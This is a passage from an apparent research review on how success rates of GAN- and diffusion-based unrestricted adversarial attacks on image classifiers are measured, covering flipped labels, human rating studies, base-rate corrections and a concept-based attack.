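An attack on a mushroom picture succeeds if people still see a mushroom but the classifier labels it "goldfish". If the guidance has turned the mushroom into a goldfish, the label is correct and the attack has failed, yet most published success rates would include both pictures. Dai and colleagues call a picture that has changed class this way a flipped-label example.

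The miscount begins with the definition. Song and colleagues require the classifier to disagree with the label that a person gives to the finished image. Dai and colleagues' formula requires it to disagree with $y$, the label that the attacker gave to the generator $\mathcal G$:

$$\{x\in\mathcal G(z_{\mathrm{adv}},y):\ f(x)\neq y\}$$

The two definitions agree only if the generator always produces an image of the class it is given, and an attack steers it toward images that may not show that class.

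The more accurate the classifier, the larger the share of its disagreements with the requested class that come from the generator drawing something else. Suppose a generator draws something else in 20 of 1,000 requests for a mushroom, and the classifier labels those 20 images correctly. If the classifier also mislabels 200 of the actual mushrooms, the generator's errors account for 20 of 220 disagreements, or 9%. If it mislabels only 10, they account for 20 of 30, or 67%. Song and colleagues argue that when the two disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator, but they say that this rests on strong assumptions.

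### Precision and recall as indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues argue that flipped labels are mainly a problem of GAN attacks, because one large change to a short noise vector can replace the object itself. Their evidence on ImageNet is precision and recall. They read a drop in precision as lower quality and a rise in recall as a sign of flipped labels. Recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones in a feature space, as Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing adversarial images on people.

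| Attack | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN attack, with BigGAN | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| GAN attack, with SAGAN | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| AdvDiff | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| DiffAttack | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiffuser | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Precision and recall do not use labels. Suppose a generator makes 500 images of mushrooms and 500 of goldfish, and an attack turns each mushroom into a goldfish and each goldfish into a mushroom. Every image now shows the wrong class, but the set as a whole looks the same, so precision and recall would barely change. Detecting the swap would require a separate calculation for each class, comparing the images requested as mushrooms only with real mushrooms, which Dai and colleagues do not report.

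The BigGAN figures also have a more ordinary explanation. High precision with low recall is typical of a generator that makes convincing pictures with little variety. Moving its noise vectors to unusual places would make the pictures more varied and less typical, which would raise recall and lower precision without changing the class any picture shows. The SAGAN row does not fit the argument, since precision rose under attack. If these measures did track changes of class, AdvDiffuser would look worse than the BigGAN attack, because its precision fell by 0.24 and the BigGAN attack's fell by 0.14.

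### Asking people what they see

A few teams have asked people directly whether the intended class is still there:

| Attack and images | Who judged | Kept the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| GAN attack of Song and colleagues, 10,000 digits against each of two classifiers | Five crowd workers per image | 86.6% and 88.8% |
| StyleGAN attack, 4,800 scenes and objects | Three crowd workers per image | 99.2% |
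| GAN attack, 50 digits, rerun by Dai and colleagues | 20 participants | 57.5% |
| AdvDiff, 50 digits | 20 participants | 89.8% |

Song and colleagues set the standard by asking workers to choose a digit, or "N/A" if the image looked illegitimate, and using the majority vote as the label. The majority was right on 99.6% of real MNIST digits, so the workers were not the main source of disagreement. Averaging obscures a large difference between digits. Only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant to show a 1 kept that label, perhaps because a small addition can make a single stroke look like something else.

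The StyleGAN result in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* is the best evidence against a general claim that GAN attacks flip labels. Images kept their original class 99.7% of the time when the attack changed only fine detail and 98.7% of the time when it changed style. Telling apart ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object is fairly easy, but reading digits is also easy, so the ease of the task may not explain these high rates.

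Dai and colleagues asked their participants to pick out flipped-label images, and counted every judgment instead of taking a majority. Participants flagged the image in 425 of 1,000 judgments for the GAN attack and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. The GAN attack's count is far higher than Song and colleagues' results would suggest, although both teams used the same type of GAN on MNIST. People who are looking for flipped labels will probably find more of them, and the comparison included no unattacked digits to show how many they would flag anyway. But the same people judged both attacks, so the way the question was asked is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

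Counting only the images that still show their original class would widen AdvDiff's lead over the GAN attack. Against LeNet5, AdvDiff had a success rate of 94.2% and the GAN attack had 88.5%. If the 50 images were typical of each attack's successes, the corrected rates would be about 85% and 51%. The study covers only MNIST, so it cannot support the same claim about ImageNet.

An earlier comparison also appears to mix success rates measured with and without human judgments. In Xinquan Chen and colleagues' test on celebrity faces, AdvDiffuser had a success rate of 99.1% and the GAN attack 91.1%. The 91.1% is identical to a figure that Song and colleagues published for the same classifier, which is the share of adversarial faces that crowd workers placed in the intended class. Fazlija and colleagues list AdvDiffuser among the attacks evaluated only with automated measures, so its 99.1% presumably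 counts the classifier's errors alone. Counted that way, the GAN attack should also score close to 100%, and AdvDiffuser's lead would disappear.

### Studies that ask whether an image looks altered

Other human studies test whether people can spot an altered image, not whether it still shows its original class. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to find the altered image in a pair, and the annotators chose wrongly 25% to 31% of the time. The altered images they missed probably kept their subject, because a change of class would have been easy to spot. The correct choices don't show whether the class changed, because a person can notice a strange texture on a hamster and still see a hamster.

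Fazlija and colleagues ran the largest study, with 346 people and six attacks, three of them based on diffusion models. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The images came from attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, starting from 2,966 photographs that it classified correctly. Fifty people rated each diffusion attack:

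| Attack | Success against ResNet-50 | Mean rating, adversarial images | Mean rating, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

None of the three attacks came near the 0.2-point gap that the team would accept as equivalent to real photographs. Fooling a robust classifier may have required larger changes to the images than fooling an ordinary one, which could make all three attacks look worse here than in their own papers.

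Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions: people give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier gives it a different one, and people do not rate it as noticeably more modified. Raters judged only the third condition. The only evidence on the first is the team's own description of ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and usually show the main object in an abstract manner. This supports the suspicion that some of ACA's successes are no longer adversarial, but it does not show how many.

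DiffAttack, ACA and Latent-HSJA, like AdvDiffuser, were tested by their designers only with automated measures. Among the attacks that work through text, the SD-NAE team checked the class of its own pictures, and Zhu and colleagues had ten volunteers rate how strongly the animal was present. An average rating, however, does not give the share of pictures that lost the animal. Cost is a weak reason not to ask raters to name the object, since Fazlija and colleagues put a full study at about £215 and the extra question would add little to that.

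### Which attacks are most likely to change the class

The risk that guidance changes an image's true class depends on the classifier used for guidance. Collins and colleagues note that guidance from an ordinary classifier usually produces a coherent image that does not show the class the classifier predicts. This is the result an attacker wants, and it suggests that changes to the true class are uncommon when the victim classifier has had no adversarial training.

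A robust classifier has learned more of what the target class looks like, so steering an image towards that class may make the image resemble it. When Zhang and colleagues steered MNIST digits towards the label 1 while keeping them near the originals in pixel distance, the results showed traces of both digits. They attribute this to their use of a product of two distributions, since an image that is likely under both may contain features of each. High success against adversarially trained networks therefore needs a human check more than success against ordinary ones.

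Attacks built for transfer carry a similar risk. NatADiff deliberately adds features of the wrong class through its two-class prompt, and Yuhang Chen and colleagues warn that optimizing for transfer generally brings in the target's appearance. Their own runner-up guidance can also do this.

### Errors that happen without an attack

A classifier also mislabels some generated pictures that nobody has attacked, and an attack deserves no credit for those.

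In a hypothetical set of 1,000 generated images, a classifier mislabels 300 before the attack and 500 after it, so the raw success rate is 50%. If the first 300 stay mislabeled, the attack changed the classifier's answer on 200 of the 700 images it had labeled correctly, or 29%. If people now see the wrong class in 50 of those 200, the attack succeeded on only 150 of the 700, or 21%.

In general, with a raw success rate $s$ and an error rate $b$ before the attack, the share of initially correct images that the attack converts is

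$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

| Raw success | $b=0$ | $b=10\%$ | $b=30\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 29% |
| 35% | 35% | 28% | 7% |

The correction hardly affects white-box results near 100%, but it can remove most of a transfer result. It could also reverse NatADiff's lead over DiffAttack in Collins and colleagues' transfer tests from ResNet-50 (51.8% against 41.6%). The classifiers mislabelled 5.7% of the photographs without an attack, and DiffAttack caused errors on about 38% of the rest. NatADiff's share was smaller if the classifiers would have mislabelled more than 22% of its generated pictures without an attack.

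The base rate of errors has to be measured with the same model and prompts as the attack. In Zhu and colleagues' test, random words in the template caused about nine times as many errors as plain requests, before any search. Fazlija and colleagues avoid the problem by using only photographs that have a single correct label and that the classifier labels correctly. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by returning an image unchanged, or by moving the classifier from one valid label to another. For a generated image, the natural equivalent of the original photograph is the image that the same starting noise produces without guidance.

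Counting only images that the classifier assigns to one chosen wrong class also removes most of the base errors, because the classifier will rarely pick that particular class out of 1,000 for a mushroom image generated without guidance. But if guidance turns the mushroom into the target object, the classifier picks the target class and the image still counts, so this scoring doesn't exclude flipped labels.

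### Keeping a concept instead of an image

Methods also differ in what they must preserve. Attacks such as DiffAttack start from one photograph, while AdvDiff and NatADiff need only preserve a class. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* generalizes the target to a concept, which can be a single image, a whole class or something in between. In one example, the concept is a particular corgi puppy with long ears and a lighter left cheek. The image must still show that puppy, but its pose, the viewpoint and the background can change.

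The method takes over Zhang and colleagues' product of a victim distribution and a distance distribution, but builds the second factor from many pictures instead of one:

1. It starts with five or six photographs of an object. Stable Diffusion XL, fine-tuned on them, makes 30 more from varied prompts that GPT-4o writes.
2. It fine-tunes a diffusion model on the enlarged set.
3. It samples from the product ten times for each target label and keeps one image.

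A distribution around a single photograph barely overlaps with the images that a classifier would give the target label, so samples from the product of the two distributions tend to be poor pictures or failed attacks. A theorem in the paper shows that the two distributions diverge less as the one around the photograph spreads out, provided that the images the classifier would give the target label lie farther from that distribution's centre than its own samples do.

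The concept attack made ResNet-50 output the chosen label for 97.8% of 780 images (26 objects, each with 30 target labels). The single-photograph version succeeded on 59.2% and DiffAttack on 84.2%. In a user study of similarity to the original, the concept attack scored 0.97, the single-photograph version 0.80, DiffAttack 0.76 and ACA 0.28. These scores are probably shares of the 780 images, since nearly all are exact multiples of 1/780. On CLIP similarity, the concept attack scored 0.83, below the single-photograph version (0.86) and the colour attack NCF (0.87), although the paper describes its method as better than the others on every measure of similarity and quality.

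The objection is that the theory does not define where a concept ends. The theorem favors a wider distribution, and one wide enough to include the target class would overlap most with the images the victim classifier assigns to that class. The only safeguard is the choice of pictures in step 1, and the paper acknowledges that a concept is "inherently abstract and subjective". Fazlija and colleagues' definition would not settle this either, because it requires an original image that the classifier got right, and here there may be none.

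When several samples rank the target label equally high, the method's cautious setting keeps the one with the lowest target probability, and its aggressive setting keeps the one with the highest. The aggressive setting raised transfer to DenseNet-161 from 3.9% to 11.5%, counting an image as a success if the target was among the top five labels, but it lowered the user-study score from 0.97 to 0.88.
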